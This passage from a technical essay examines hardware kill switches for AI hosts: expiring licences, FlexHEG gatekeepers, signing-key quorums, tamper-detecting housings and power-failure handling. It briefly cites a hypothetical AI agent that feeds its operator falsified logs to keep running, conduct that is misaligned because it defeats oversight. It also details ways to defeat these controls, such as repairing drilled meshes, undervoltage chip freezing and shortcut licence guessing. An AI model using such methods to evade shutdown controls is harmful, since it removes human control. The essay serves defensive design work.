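But any failure in the supply of licences also causes a shutdown. A fault at the signing service could stop every host that depends on it at about the same time, even if nothing is wrong with any of them. That may be tolerable for a training run that can resume from a saved copy, but much less so for a model that helps run a hospital.

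A dead man's switch also helps only if somebody is prepared to withhold the licence. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI detected its agents' activity six days after the activity had ended. Daily licences would have kept renewing throughout, unless each renewal depended on a check that caught the agents sooner. Checking the host's own logs may not be enough. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gives its operator falsified logs for weeks, and a signing service that trusted those logs would have kept the agent running.

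I think silence should count as an order to stop, but not as the only one. A signed stop command can act within seconds on any host that receives it, and hosts that don't receive it stop when their permission to run runs out. The module therefore needs one rule to stop on a valid command and a separate rule to stop when permission runs out.

### FlexHEG's gatekeeper

FlexHEG, the design discussed above for checking an accelerator's work, shows how licences could be combined with more detailed control. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes enclosing each accelerator and a secure processor in a sealed housing that destroys secrets and disables the accelerator if somebody breaks in. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator goes through this processor.

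The interlock connects the secure processor to the accelerator. It gives the processor the information it needs to determine whether the work is allowed, and lets it block the work if it isn't. The secure processor can cut the accelerator's outside communications or restrict its power. It can also encrypt results so that only approved machines can read them. If it stops passing on instructions, the accelerator should finish those it has already received and then run out of work. None of these methods damages the chip, so legitimate work can resume later.

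This arrangement doesn't require complete trust in the accelerator, whose design is usually secret. The secure processor can be a separate chip with a published design, and auditors could compare samples with that design. One proposed version uses three processors from different manufacturers and acts when two of them agree. The drawback is that somebody could divert accelerators in the supply chain before the secure processor is attached, though pairing would also help here.

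Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all of an accelerator's traffic would also take around 3% of the total computing power of an Nvidia H100 moving 900 gigabytes a second, if the chip had no dedicated circuits for it. They considered the overall design feasible but were unsure how well it would resist attack by a state. A 2024 effort to build a prototype from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit was not intended to meet the full security requirements.

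FlexHEG's licences mainly exist to force updates. An owner could otherwise avoid a new rule by declining to install it, so the secure processor would need a regularly renewed licence specifying the oldest firmware version it may still run. Without a current licence, the processor would block the accelerator. The report's example is renewal every three months, so an owner could ignore a new rule for up to that long. That might be acceptable for a slowly changing treaty, but it's far too long for an emergency. The interval is adjustable, though, so the same mechanism could work with much shorter licences.

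### Petrie's licence protocol, step by step

Petrie replaces the single gatekeeper with thousands of licence-checking circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right. A block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

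Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. **Power-on.** The block's allowance starts at zero, so the logic it controls does not work yet.
2. **Nonce.** A small circuit in the block generates a random 128-bit number.
3. **Request.** Another part of the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and exports them. The owner passes them to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
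4. **Signature.** If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed result is the licence.
5. **Check.** The block uses a public key to verify that the signature is genuine and that it belongs to the current nonce. If both are right, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. **Countdown.** Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
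7. **Halt.** At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until a new licence arrives.

Because the allowance starts at zero, switching the chip off and on never restores permission. An owner can't store a licensed chip unpowered and use its remaining allowance later, and the basic design doesn't need permanent memory to track how much has been used. However, every restart, even after an accidental power failure, has to wait for the authoriser. The part that collects nonces must also work while the rest of the chip is halted, or the chip could never request its first licence.

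The part that collects licences doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it could lose or delay a licence but can't forge one. Unlike the secret key in Forzani's circuit, the public key is of no use to an attacker who reads it out of a chip. To stop an attacker replacing the public key, Petrie builds it permanently into the circuit during manufacture.

The blocks keep separate counts and may not all reach zero at once. If one stops routing data while its neighbours continue, the calculation in progress will probably produce wrong results, so the host should save its work before the allowance runs low. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. If one method works on every block, defeating thousands of them may not be thousands of times harder than defeating one.

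In the basic protocol, random nonces show that a licence is fresh but don't identify the chips that produced them. An owner with 1,000 permitted accelerators and 100 stolen ones could mix their nonces, so the authoriser would have to count requests and limit the total for each customer. Petrie's alternative block avoids this problem by building each nonce from the block's identity number and a counter. This requires permanent memory but would let the authoriser refuse particular chips.

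### Could a nonce repeat?

If a block happened to generate a nonce that the authoriser had signed before, an attacker who kept the old licence could use it again. Petrie estimates the chance in a footnote. The factors he lists are 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block each day, and five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

He gives the total as 36 trillion, but it comes to 3.65 trillion. His figure would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁶. The footnote gives 10⁻²⁵, so the correction makes the design look slightly safer.

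Even if an attacker made every block on all million chips generate a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be below two in a billion, and that match would unlock one block for one licence period. These odds assume that the numbers are random. A faulty or manipulated generator that produced only a few thousand different values would soon repeat them. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness to guard against this.

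Petrie also proposes mixing in other kinds of block, so that a break in one form of cryptography doesn't unlock the whole chip. One variant uses no cryptography. The authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal the 50 that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences, up to half the secret is public, so an attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for a new licence. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second.

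That estimate is too optimistic if the attacker can also request new nonces. With half the bits known, roughly one nonce in 6,500 selects 12 or fewer unknown bits, which leaves at most 4,096 guesses. If each new nonce and each guess takes one second, the expected time for the attack falls from a year to a few hours. The block would need to limit new nonces as well as wrong answers, or retire before so much of its secret is public.

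### How long should a licence last?

A host can't tell a refused licence from a broken network, because no licence arrives in either case. A machine that can keep running through an eight-hour network outage can therefore also run for eight hours after somebody decides to stop it and cuts it off, and better cryptography can't remove this trade-off.

A host should renew before its licence runs out, because otherwise even a brief fault at the wrong moment would stop it. The following illustrative examples assume that each renewal resets the time remaining to the full length of the licence.

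| Licence length | Renewal | Longest run after a cut-off | Outage the host is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Every 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

A machine with a 24-hour licence can keep running through most ordinary network trouble, but it can also run for up to a day after being cut off. A one-hour licence reduces that to an hour, but any longer outage shuts the machine down. Renewing more often makes the machine more resilient to outages without lengthening the licence, but it can never survive an outage longer than the time it might run without permission.

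Even an hour is too long to prevent some harms, since copying a model's weights out took about 13 minutes in the earlier example. A ten-minute licence might expire in time, but five minutes of network trouble could then stop the host, and most operators would object. This is another reason to have a separate stop command. The licence only needs to cover cases where somebody blocks that command, so it doesn't have to be short enough for the fastest emergencies.

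Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a backup. That fits his concern with large-scale unauthorised use. For a host whose model might cause serious damage in an afternoon, I'd want licences that last closer to an hour and at least two independent network routes.

The table also assumes that a licence expires after a set time, whereas Petrie's blocks count operations. An allowance that lasts 24 hours at full speed would last two days at half speed. Adding a full allowance at each early renewal would extend the running time further, since a host that renewed with 12 hours left and received another 24 would have 36. The authoriser can avoid this build-up by issuing smaller top-ups.

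Petrie and colleagues found a related problem with cycle counters in FlexHEG. An owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up usage for later, so the researchers suggest requiring usage reports. A protected clock would prevent the saving, but it needs its own power supply and gives attackers another target. Counting operations makes sense for limiting the size of a training run. For that purpose, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving chips a computing budget and shutting them down or severely slowing them once it runs out. For an emergency switch, however, the important limit is how long the machine can keep running.

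Licences that expire quickly create a lot of traffic. On Petrie's figures, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need about 23,000 signatures a second for two renewals a day, and about 280,000 a second for hourly ones. Each chip's renewal also sends a thousand 16-byte nonces out of the building, a total of 16 kilobytes, which is close to Petrie's own estimate of about 10. This is a tiny amount, but an operator who keeps a data centre cut off from the internet may not want any random-looking data to leave, since it could hide something else. Petrie's nonces need a route out as well as a route back, whereas FlexHEG's dated licences could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries traffic in one direction only.

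### Who holds the signing keys?

The obvious precautions against losing the authoriser's private key make it easier to steal. A backup in another country protects against a fire, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the key from.

A stolen key is especially serious in Petrie's design because the public key is part of the chip, so the authoriser can't simply replace the key as a website would. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. FlexHEG's keys would be easier to change, because an approved update can alter the list of parties who sign and the number of signatures needed. But the update process would then have to be as secure as the keys.

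Both designs would use a quorum, meaning that a minimum number of independent parties must sign. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over five years and, separately, a 5% chance of losing it. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
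| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Three of five is the balanced choice here. The true risks would be higher if all five holders bought the same security module, used the same contractor or answered to the same government, because one failure could then affect several keys.

No committee can personally approve 23,000 signatures a second, so each holder would run a server that signs automatically until somebody tells it to stop. These servers need protection from the same intruders and AI systems that the switch is meant to control.

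The quorum also determines who can shut everything down. If licences need three signatures out of five, any three holders can stop every chip by refusing to sign, without giving a reason. To keep legitimate users from being locked out, Petrie and colleagues propose that an owner could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many accelerators may work together. But a dangerous model small enough to fit within that limit would also keep running, so a module meant as a kill switch probably can't offer the same guarantee.

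## How can the module detect that it is being opened, and what should it do then?

Signatures and licences stop forged messages but not physical tampering. An owner who gets inside the module's housing could read its keys, disconnect its sensors or wire the actuator permanently to "run". The module has to detect the intrusion before the owner can do any of these things, and then respond in a way that the owner can't undo.

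Nearly every intrusion sensor measures some property of the closed housing and raises an alarm when a later measurement differs from the first by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is low, heat or vibration can set off the alarm and stop a healthy host, but if it is high, a careful attacker can stay below it. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma. Every sensor faces it, though some distinguish attacks from ordinary disturbances much better than others.

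### Switches and light sensors

A lid switch detects whether the lid is pressing on a contact. It misses an attacker who gets in another way, such as through a vent or a hole in the side, and a badly fitted lid or a worn contact can cause a false alarm. Some high-security equipment still relies on one. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) cites the module behind Amazon's key management service, which has a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers the erasure of its keys.

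HP used a more elaborate version in its Atalla security module. Two covers clamp tightly onto the circuit board, and prying them apart relieves the pressure and opens several electrical connections. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, compares HP's module with IBM's.

A light sensor works only in a housing that is normally dark, which rules out most servers because they have air vents. It misses an intruder who works in the dark, and a torch held near a small gap could trigger it. IBM uses light sensors only to back up a mesh.

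### Meshes

A security mesh is a set of conductive tracks that run back and forth over the whole housing and trigger an alarm when broken. For IBM's 4765 coprocessor, a card that stores keys and performs cryptography for banks, the supplier prints the tracks on a flexible sheet, wraps it around every side of the circuit board and covers it with a hard, opaque resin. The sheet has four layers, and the tracks on the most sensitive one are at most 0.3 mm apart. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance and erases the keys if one breaks. The layout varies between devices, so an attacker who has mapped one mesh can't simply reuse the map on another.

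A mesh can miss a probe thinner than its spacing, or a small area that an attacker has short-circuited. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) calculates that bypassing a 5 mm square of a 100 mm square mesh changes its resistance by about 0.25%. A temperature change of about 0.6°C would change the resistance of copper tracks by the same amount. A circuit can correct for temperature when the whole mesh is equally warm, but a mesh around an AI accelerator would have hot and cool areas that shift with the computing load.

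A mesh's monitoring circuit also has to run on battery power from the factory onwards, and heat or vibration in transit can set it off. Suppliers therefore tend to use priority shipping, with insulated boxes and gel packs. Even in use, IBM specifies the 4765 only for 10 to 35°C.

### Housings that contain their own key

A PUF enclosure derives its key from the housing's electrical properties. The device never stores the key permanently, so an attacker cannot read it while the power is off, and the housing needs no battery to protect the key.

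Immler and colleagues built a cover of this kind with ordinary flexible circuit board technology. It follows B-TREPID, a 2018 envelope that required a custom manufacturing process. The cover has 16 transmitting and 16 receiving electrodes, and small manufacturing variations give each cover a different pattern of capacitance (the capacity to hold electric charge) between the electrodes.

At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures 128 differences between capacitances and derives a key from them. It saves some correction data and discards the key. Each time the device starts, the circuit goes through four steps:

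1. It checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It checks whether the capacitances themselves have changed too much.
3. It measures the 128 differences again, removes small errors with the correction data, and recomputes the key.
4. It uses the key to decrypt and authenticate the protected data, then keeps checking for intrusion while the device runs.

The researchers made 115 covers and drilled several of them. A single 0.3 mm hole cut at least one electrode of each kind, and they estimate that it would disturb at least 23 of the 128 differences. Each difference contributes about 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so the hole destroys about 80 bits, and an attacker would have to search some 10²⁴ possibilities to recover the key.

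Repairing the damage helped the attacker a lot. After the researchers drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes, 18 differences were still wrong, leaving 62 bits to guess. They had made this repair easier by doing some of it before fitting the cover. With a repaired 0.3 mm hole, only 8 differences were wrong, leaving about 28 bits, or roughly 200 million guesses, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The separate capacitance check would have caught both attacks, but the damaged key would no longer have been enough protection by itself.

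Between −20 and 60°C, temperature also causes errors, typically in fewer than three to five of the differences, compared with eight for the best repair. That margin is thin, and it comes from tests of one measuring board and three covers not yet sealed in resin. When the researchers aged some covers with heat and humidity, the material expanded and the loose flaps at the edges gave bad readings. They expect resin to prevent this.

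The main advantage of a PUF enclosure for a kill switch is that cutting the power first does not help an attacker. If someone drills into the enclosure while the module is off, the module cannot regenerate the correct key when it is turned back on. While the module is running, however, the key is already in memory, so the active sensors still have to detect the attack before the attacker can read it.

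### Filling the case with radio waves

Anti-Tamper Radio monitors the space inside a metal case. One antenna transmits, another receives, and the boards, cables and walls reflect the signal along many paths. A foreign object changes the pattern. Staat and colleagues measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If *a* is the strength at one frequency now and *b* is the reference, the deviation at that frequency is

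(*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²)

which is 0 when the two match and approaches 1 when they are very different. The average over all frequencies gives a single number to compare with the threshold.

A robot then lowered needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. Detection was harder in a working server, because its fans and changing temperature also alter the radio pattern. For ten days, the researchers switched the processor load between 0 and 100% while the robot inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 positions. They ignored the 30% of frequencies that had varied most in normal use. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions, and a pair of radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. Neither gave a false alarm.

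These results slightly overstate how well the system works. The researchers set the threshold so that no legitimate reading would exceed it, so there could be no false alarms in that data. The 117 positions were also in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions, and if the system had missed it at all the others, the detection rate would have been at most 68%. More antennas might fix that, but radio waves are also poor at detecting objects close to the case's walls, and the underside of the server's main circuit board probably falls in this blind region. The tests also didn't include plastic tools, which would disturb the waves less than metal does.

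The method is attractive because it can cover a whole server and staff can record a new reference after a repair. However, a saboteur could switch off the host without opening anything by jamming the radio, which triggers the tamper response. Staat and colleagues argue for this reason that jamming gains an attacker nothing, but that reasoning applies to a thief who wants the keys, not to a saboteur. The metal case gives some protection against outside signals, and the prototype had no trouble in a busy office building, though nobody there was trying to jam it.

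In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) list signal manipulation, noise and radio regulations among the problems with anti-tamper radio. They added a surface with adjustable reflections to change the radio pattern inside the case, and found that it could improve security, sensitivity and robustness.

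### A housing that spins

Götte and Scheuermann spin a coarse, cheap mesh around a stationary computer, which makes the mesh hard to touch. An accelerometer on the mesh measures the outward acceleration, ω²*r*, where ω is the rotation speed in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions a minute and 10 cm from the axis, this is about 110 times the acceleration of gravity. If an attacker slows the mesh to half speed, the reading falls to a quarter, which even an ordinary accelerometer can detect. A person couldn't survive rotating with the mesh, so the attacker would probably have to build a robot that can work while rotating with it.

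The design is weakest at the shaft, because the mesh moves slowly near the axis and the shaft has to pass through it. A production version would need extra protection there, which the prototype lacks.

Bumps and earthquakes are unlikely to cause false alarms. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan produced ground accelerations of about 0.3 times gravity, far below what the sensor measures in normal operation. Worn bearings or a power failure that outlasts the backup battery are more likely causes, because either would stop the mesh. Götte and Scheuermann suggest monitoring vibration for early signs of wear, so that staff can move the keys to a spare unit before the alarm goes off.

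### A sensor on the back of the chip

AMD announced a different approach in 2026 with its Versal TR chips. As TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains, most high-performance chips sit face down in their package, with the bare silicon back facing up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so somebody who removes the lid can observe the transistors through the back, or use a laser to cause errors, without touching the protective mesh on the front.

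AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, over the entire back of the main chip. If an attacker tampers with this layer or removes it, the main chip will not start. AMD also advertises "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces but hasn't explained it. It may mean that the main chip accepts only its own sensor layer, which would prevent an attacker from fitting a substitute.

Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody outside AMD can test what the sensors miss or how often they fire by mistake. AMD says that the chips are not tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified kinds of attack. It is selling them for defence systems, network equipment, finance and industry, and they are not the accelerators that run large AI models. A kill switch would also need a way to stop a chip that is already running, which refusing to start does not do.

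### What a FIPS certificate shows

Buyers of protected hardware usually look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. It has four levels of physical security:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade components and little else.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings, and hides the interior from view.
- Level 3 adds a strong housing and a tamper response that erases the keys when somebody opens a cover or door.
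- Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, it should also protect itself when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and resist deliberately induced faults.

Few products reach level 4, the highest rating. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices in 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

IBM's coprocessors are the best-known example. The 4758, from around 2000, had a mesh around its core, along with temperature and radiation sensors. The 4765 and 4767 kept the same basic construction, and both have level 4 certificates. Staat and colleagues report that the security researcher Ross Anderson analysed the 4758 and found that it protected well against physical attack. The design is sound for a module that has to protect keys inside a small, cool box.

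A certificate means that a laboratory tested a particular version of a product against the standard's requirements, but it doesn't measure how much effort a successful attack would take. HP's Atalla module and IBM's 4765 both reached level 4 under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, but HP's mesh was a single loop with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, much coarser than IBM's and the same in every unit. HP also had a level 3 certificate for the Atalla, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version erased its keys when the temperature left a certain range. So the housing of a level 4 module may be no harder to drill than that of a level 3 module.

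Also, the standard is about protecting keys, so a module could pass at level 4 with its relay exposed outside the housing. Buyers can't easily check the design themselves, since neither IBM nor Private Machines publishes much about its tamper protection.

### Heat, cables and repairs

AI accelerators are much harder to seal than bank equipment, mainly because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, and some versions of its Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, draw up to 1,400.

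A conventional sealed module passes its heat through the resin. Götte and Scheuermann considered a layer 5 mm thick and 5 cm square, made of a typical heat-conducting resin. It warms by 2°C for every watt that flows through it. If the chip can be at most 60°C hotter than the surrounding air, the limit is

60 / 2 = 30 watts

Each accelerator would need a layer of the same resin about 34 cm square to let 1,400 watts through, with the heat spread perfectly evenly across it. Their own design has slots in the spinning mesh that let air through, and they estimate that a good processor cooler could remove 600 watts this way. That is 20 times as much as with resin, but less than half the heat one of these accelerators produces.

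Liquid cooling can handle the heat, but pipes carrying coolant through the wall leave gaps that the sensors must cover. The cold plate, a metal block with coolant channels, could instead form part of the wall, so that no pipe enters the housing. The plate would then need its own tamper detection, and a plastic mesh between it and the chip would block the heat again. A silicon sensor layer like AMD's might work better. Silicon conducts heat roughly a hundred times better than the resin, so a layer 0.1 mm thick over a chip of 8 square centimetres would add only about 1°C at 1,000 watts. The bond between the layer and the chip would add more, but how much depends on details that AMD hasn't published.

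Fast data links also make AI hardware difficult to seal. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, and Nvidia doubled that in the following generation. Designers of bank modules put filters where cables cross the boundary, to stop secrets leaking as electrical noise. A filter that blocks high frequencies would also block a fast data signal, so an AI host would need optical fibre or some other way to separate the signal from the noise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast links as the main practical obstacles to sealing AI hardware, and notes limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

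Repairs also affect how much hardware each housing should enclose. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year. A company with 100,000 of them would have to replace about 14 a day. If each accelerator has its own sealed housing, staff can remove and discard the failed unit without opening it. If the housing encloses a server with eight accelerators, replacing one means opening the protection around seven healthy ones.

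Petrie and Aarne point out that choosing a boundary involves trade-offs between security, maintenance and how soon the design could be ready. The table shows these trade-offs for an AI host.

| What the housing encloses | Heat | Data links | Repairs | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the module | Easy to remove | A few slow cables | Simple | The accelerator and the wire to the actuator |
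| The back of the accelerator chip | Passes through a thin layer of silicon | Unaffected | Replace the chip | The circuit board and its power supply |
| One accelerator with its module | A kilowatt or more must cross the wall | Every fast link crosses the wall | Replace the sealed unit | Links to other accelerators |
| A whole server | Ten kilowatts or more must cross the wall | Only links to other servers cross | Staff must open the housing | Little, if the sensors cover everything |

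FlexHEG's sealed housing around each accelerator rightly encloses the actuator, but it also brings the hardest cooling and data problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest layering several protections, for example by making the PUF from a conductive mesh embedded in the enclosure's wall. The 14 cm square cover that Immler and colleagues tested is the closest thing to a prototype of such a wall, but it was not designed to sit beside a heat source of more than a kilowatt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

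For designs that staff have to open, Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving a trusted technician a signed token that permits them to switch off one unit during a set period. Afterwards, the operator checks the unit's cryptographic identity to confirm it is the same device. Independent witnesses can attend if the risk justifies it. The operator issues the token in their scheme, but with a kill switch the operator may be the attacker, so the regulator or whoever else signs the licences would have to issue it.

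### Choosing a response

The housing mostly serves to delay an attacker long enough for the module to respond. An owner with a private laboratory has months to break in, and David Boak of the US National Security Agency said in a 1973 lecture, cited by Götte and Scheuermann, that even the best safes withstand an expert using force for only minutes.

The mildest response is to send an alarm. A false alarm leads only to an inspection. An alarm may be enough against an owner who fears getting caught, but it is useless against one who ignores inspectors. The owner may also be able to block the message, so inspectors would have to treat missing messages as an alarm too.

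The module can also stop the host and refuse to restart it until somebody has inspected the housing. A false alarm then destroys the work in progress and delays the restart until an inspector can get there. But the keys are still in the module, so an attacker who continues may be able to extract them and restart the host.

Erasing the keys removes that possibility, and the authoriser can load new ones if the alarm turns out to be false. Erasure disables the accelerator only if the accelerator depends on one of those keys, as it could in FlexHEG. Keeping a backup of the key to the model's weights elsewhere would prevent a false alarm from destroying the model and would preserve evidence after a real one.

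The module can go further and disable the chip permanently. Many chips contain fuses, tiny elements that an electric current can change irreversibly. The chip can check them when it starts and stop if the module has burnt them. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes an IBM coprocessor whose housing can signal it to wipe its data and burn fuses. Burning them takes power, so the module needs a reserve that an attacker can't cut off. An attacker can still learn something about the design from the disabled chip, and often has more than one chip to work on.

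Fuses make false alarms expensive. Suppose each accelerator costs $30,000 and has one false alarm every hundred years on average. A company with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 of them a year, worth $30 million, even with no attacks. Requiring two different sensors to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95% of intrusions, both will detect the same intrusion only about 90% of the time.

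Physically destroying the chip is the most drastic option. It could injure people and start fires, and it would make a false alarm impossible to reverse. If burnt fuses already prevent the chip from running, destroying it adds little.

The right response depends on who has the machine. If it belongs to a company that inspectors can visit, the module could stop the host at the first clear sign of intrusion, erase its keys if a second sensor also detects it, and leave the fuses intact. A hostile government wouldn't let inspectors in, so a module it holds should erase the keys and burn the fuses as soon as the housing is clearly open. The authoriser would have to choose between these settings before delivery, and the owner must not be able to change the setting afterwards.

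## What does the module do when the power fails or its surroundings change?

A voltage sensor gives the same reading when a storm cuts the mains, when a technician unplugs a server, and when an attacker pulls the cord before drilling into the module. If the module erased its keys every time it lost power, one thunderstorm could disable a whole data centre, but if it did nothing, an attacker could turn off the tamper sensors by cutting the power.

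Other evidence can sometimes distinguish an attack from an ordinary outage or repair. If one host loses power while its neighbours on the same feed keep running, the cause is local. A signed maintenance permit could account for a repair. But an owner who wants to attack the module can switch off the whole hall or invent a repair.

The module can handle a power failure without identifying its cause if it has separate rules for the host and the keys. A power failure should always stop the host, which has probably lost its own supply anyway. The module should keep the keys while its tamper sensors run on backup energy, and erase them only if a sensor detects an intrusion or the backup is about to run out.

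### A relay that needs power to stay closed

The actuator can be a relay that stops the host whenever the module loses power. A spring pushes the relay's contacts apart, and the host runs only while current through a coil holds them together. If the module's supply fails or somebody cuts its wire, the spring opens the contacts. Lift brakes work the same way, with electricity holding the brake off and a spring applying it when the power fails. Petrie's licence-checking circuits do something similar inside the accelerator, because their allowance is zero after every restart.

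The drawback is that a fault in the module's own supply now stops a healthy host. A server's power supply typically stores enough energy to keep the server running through a dip of 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the relay should stay closed for at least that long. It shouldn't stay closed for much longer, or the host would keep running after somebody had cut the module's power. The long-lasting backup should therefore power the keys and sensors, but not the relay.

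### Energy for the keys and sensors

If the module keeps its keys in memory that needs power, an outage eventually erases them. Keys in flash memory survive an outage, but the module can't erase them once its energy has run out. Many designs use powered memory with a small battery. O'Gara and colleagues include a secure power source among the components of hardware mechanisms for governing AI. The batteryless housings described above avoid the problem for stored keys.

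A capacitor can cover the first few seconds. As an illustration, suppose a 1-farad capacitor discharges from 5 volts to 3, the lowest voltage at which the module works. The energy it delivers is

½ × 1 × (5² − 3²) = 8 joules

A capacitor that supplies 8 joules could run a half-watt module for 16 seconds. That is plenty of time to erase a 32-byte key, but far too little to last through an overnight outage. An accelerator drawing 1,000 watts would use that energy in 8 milliseconds, so the capacitor cannot keep the host running.

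A battery lasts much longer if the module draws very little current. With a capacity of 1,000 milliampere-hours and a draw of 10 microamps, it lasts

1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 hours

or about 11 years. Batteries also lose charge on their own. If this one loses 1% of its original capacity each year, it lasts about 10 years.

With an average current limit of 10 microamps, a sensor that needs 10 milliamps could run for only one millisecond in every second, and even that would use the whole limit. The gaps between readings may be acceptable in storage, because nobody can drill through a wall and reach a key in one second, but a fast electrical pulse could easily occur between two readings.

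The module's battery will eventually run down, and an attacker can wait for that or chill the battery to weaken it sooner. The module should therefore erase its keys while it still has enough energy to do so. A spare module forgotten in a warehouse will then need new keys, which is inconvenient but safe.

When outside power returns, the module should check whether its backup lasted throughout and whether any sensor detected an intrusion. If both checks pass, it can request a new licence and close the relay. If the backup ran out, nobody knows what happened in the meantime, and the authoriser should refuse a licence until somebody has inspected the housing.

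### Memory that outlasts its power

Memory keeps its contents for a time after the power is cut, an effect engineers call data remanence. In a computer's main memory, each bit is a small electric charge, which typically takes seconds to leak away at room temperature and can take minutes or longer in the cold. An attacker who cools the memory first may have time to restart the machine with other software and read what is left. The module should therefore overwrite its keys rather than just cut power to the memory that holds them, and a falling temperature should trigger the overwrite before the memory is cold enough to retain its contents for longer.

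A partial loss of power can be more dangerous than a complete one. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering the voltage quickly can freeze a chip before its defences act. At roughly half the normal voltage, transistors become too weak to switch one another, and the clock stops. Flip-flops, which each store one bit, keep their data because they need less voltage to hold it than the rest of the chip needs to work. A further drop would destroy the data, but the chip can resume where it stopped if the voltage rises.

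The researchers tested this on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture. They added a recently published clock sensor, which detected that the clock had stopped. But the circuit that should have overwritten the secret needed one more clock edge, and at that voltage it failed to store the new value.

The chip's built-in alarm caught a voltage drop that took about 400 microseconds but missed one that took 80. The sensor is rated at a million readings a second, which should allow dozens during the faster drop. Mitard and colleagues suspect that each reading takes longer to pass through the converter than the sampling rate implies, and that the chip froze before the alarm could respond. To judge whether a module can react in time, a buyer therefore needs to know the delay from the disturbance to the completed erasure, which the sampling rate doesn't provide.

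Once the chip is frozen, the attacker can take as long as necessary to read it. One method scans the back of the silicon with an infrared laser, and another measures how radio-frequency signals reflect from the chip's power wiring. The laser scan took about 35 minutes for one flip-flop. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key one bit at a time would take about 150 hours. Attackers can rent the equipment for a few hundred dollars an hour. At an assumed $300 an hour, the scan would cost about $45,000. Scanning several bits together would be cheaper, but a key stored as several random shares would take longer to read.

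To carry out this attack, someone must have a running module and a similar unit to practice on, and must modify the board's power supply. An owner with a laboratory can do this, but a remote intruder or an insider with ten minutes can't.

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026), the version accepted for a 2026 conference, extends the results to a Microchip FPGA with clock and voltage sensors built into its silicon. It also reports that the attack defeats the alert handler of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, running on an FPGA. Neither version tested the attack on an AI accelerator, but the weakness isn't limited to chips that customers can configure. In *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, AMD accepts that the technique can generally work on any chip without an effective response to low voltage.

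Freezing a kill switch's module might help even an attacker who never reads the keys. If an output stayed in the position that holds the relay closed, the host could keep running and the module couldn't stop it. Mitard and colleagues didn't test this. A designer can guard against it by making the relay stay closed only while it receives a constantly alternating signal, so that an output stuck in either position opens the contacts. Industrial safety equipment often uses this method. The circuit that drives the relay then has to be inside the protected housing too, or an attacker could supply their own alternating signal.

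### Erasing without a clock

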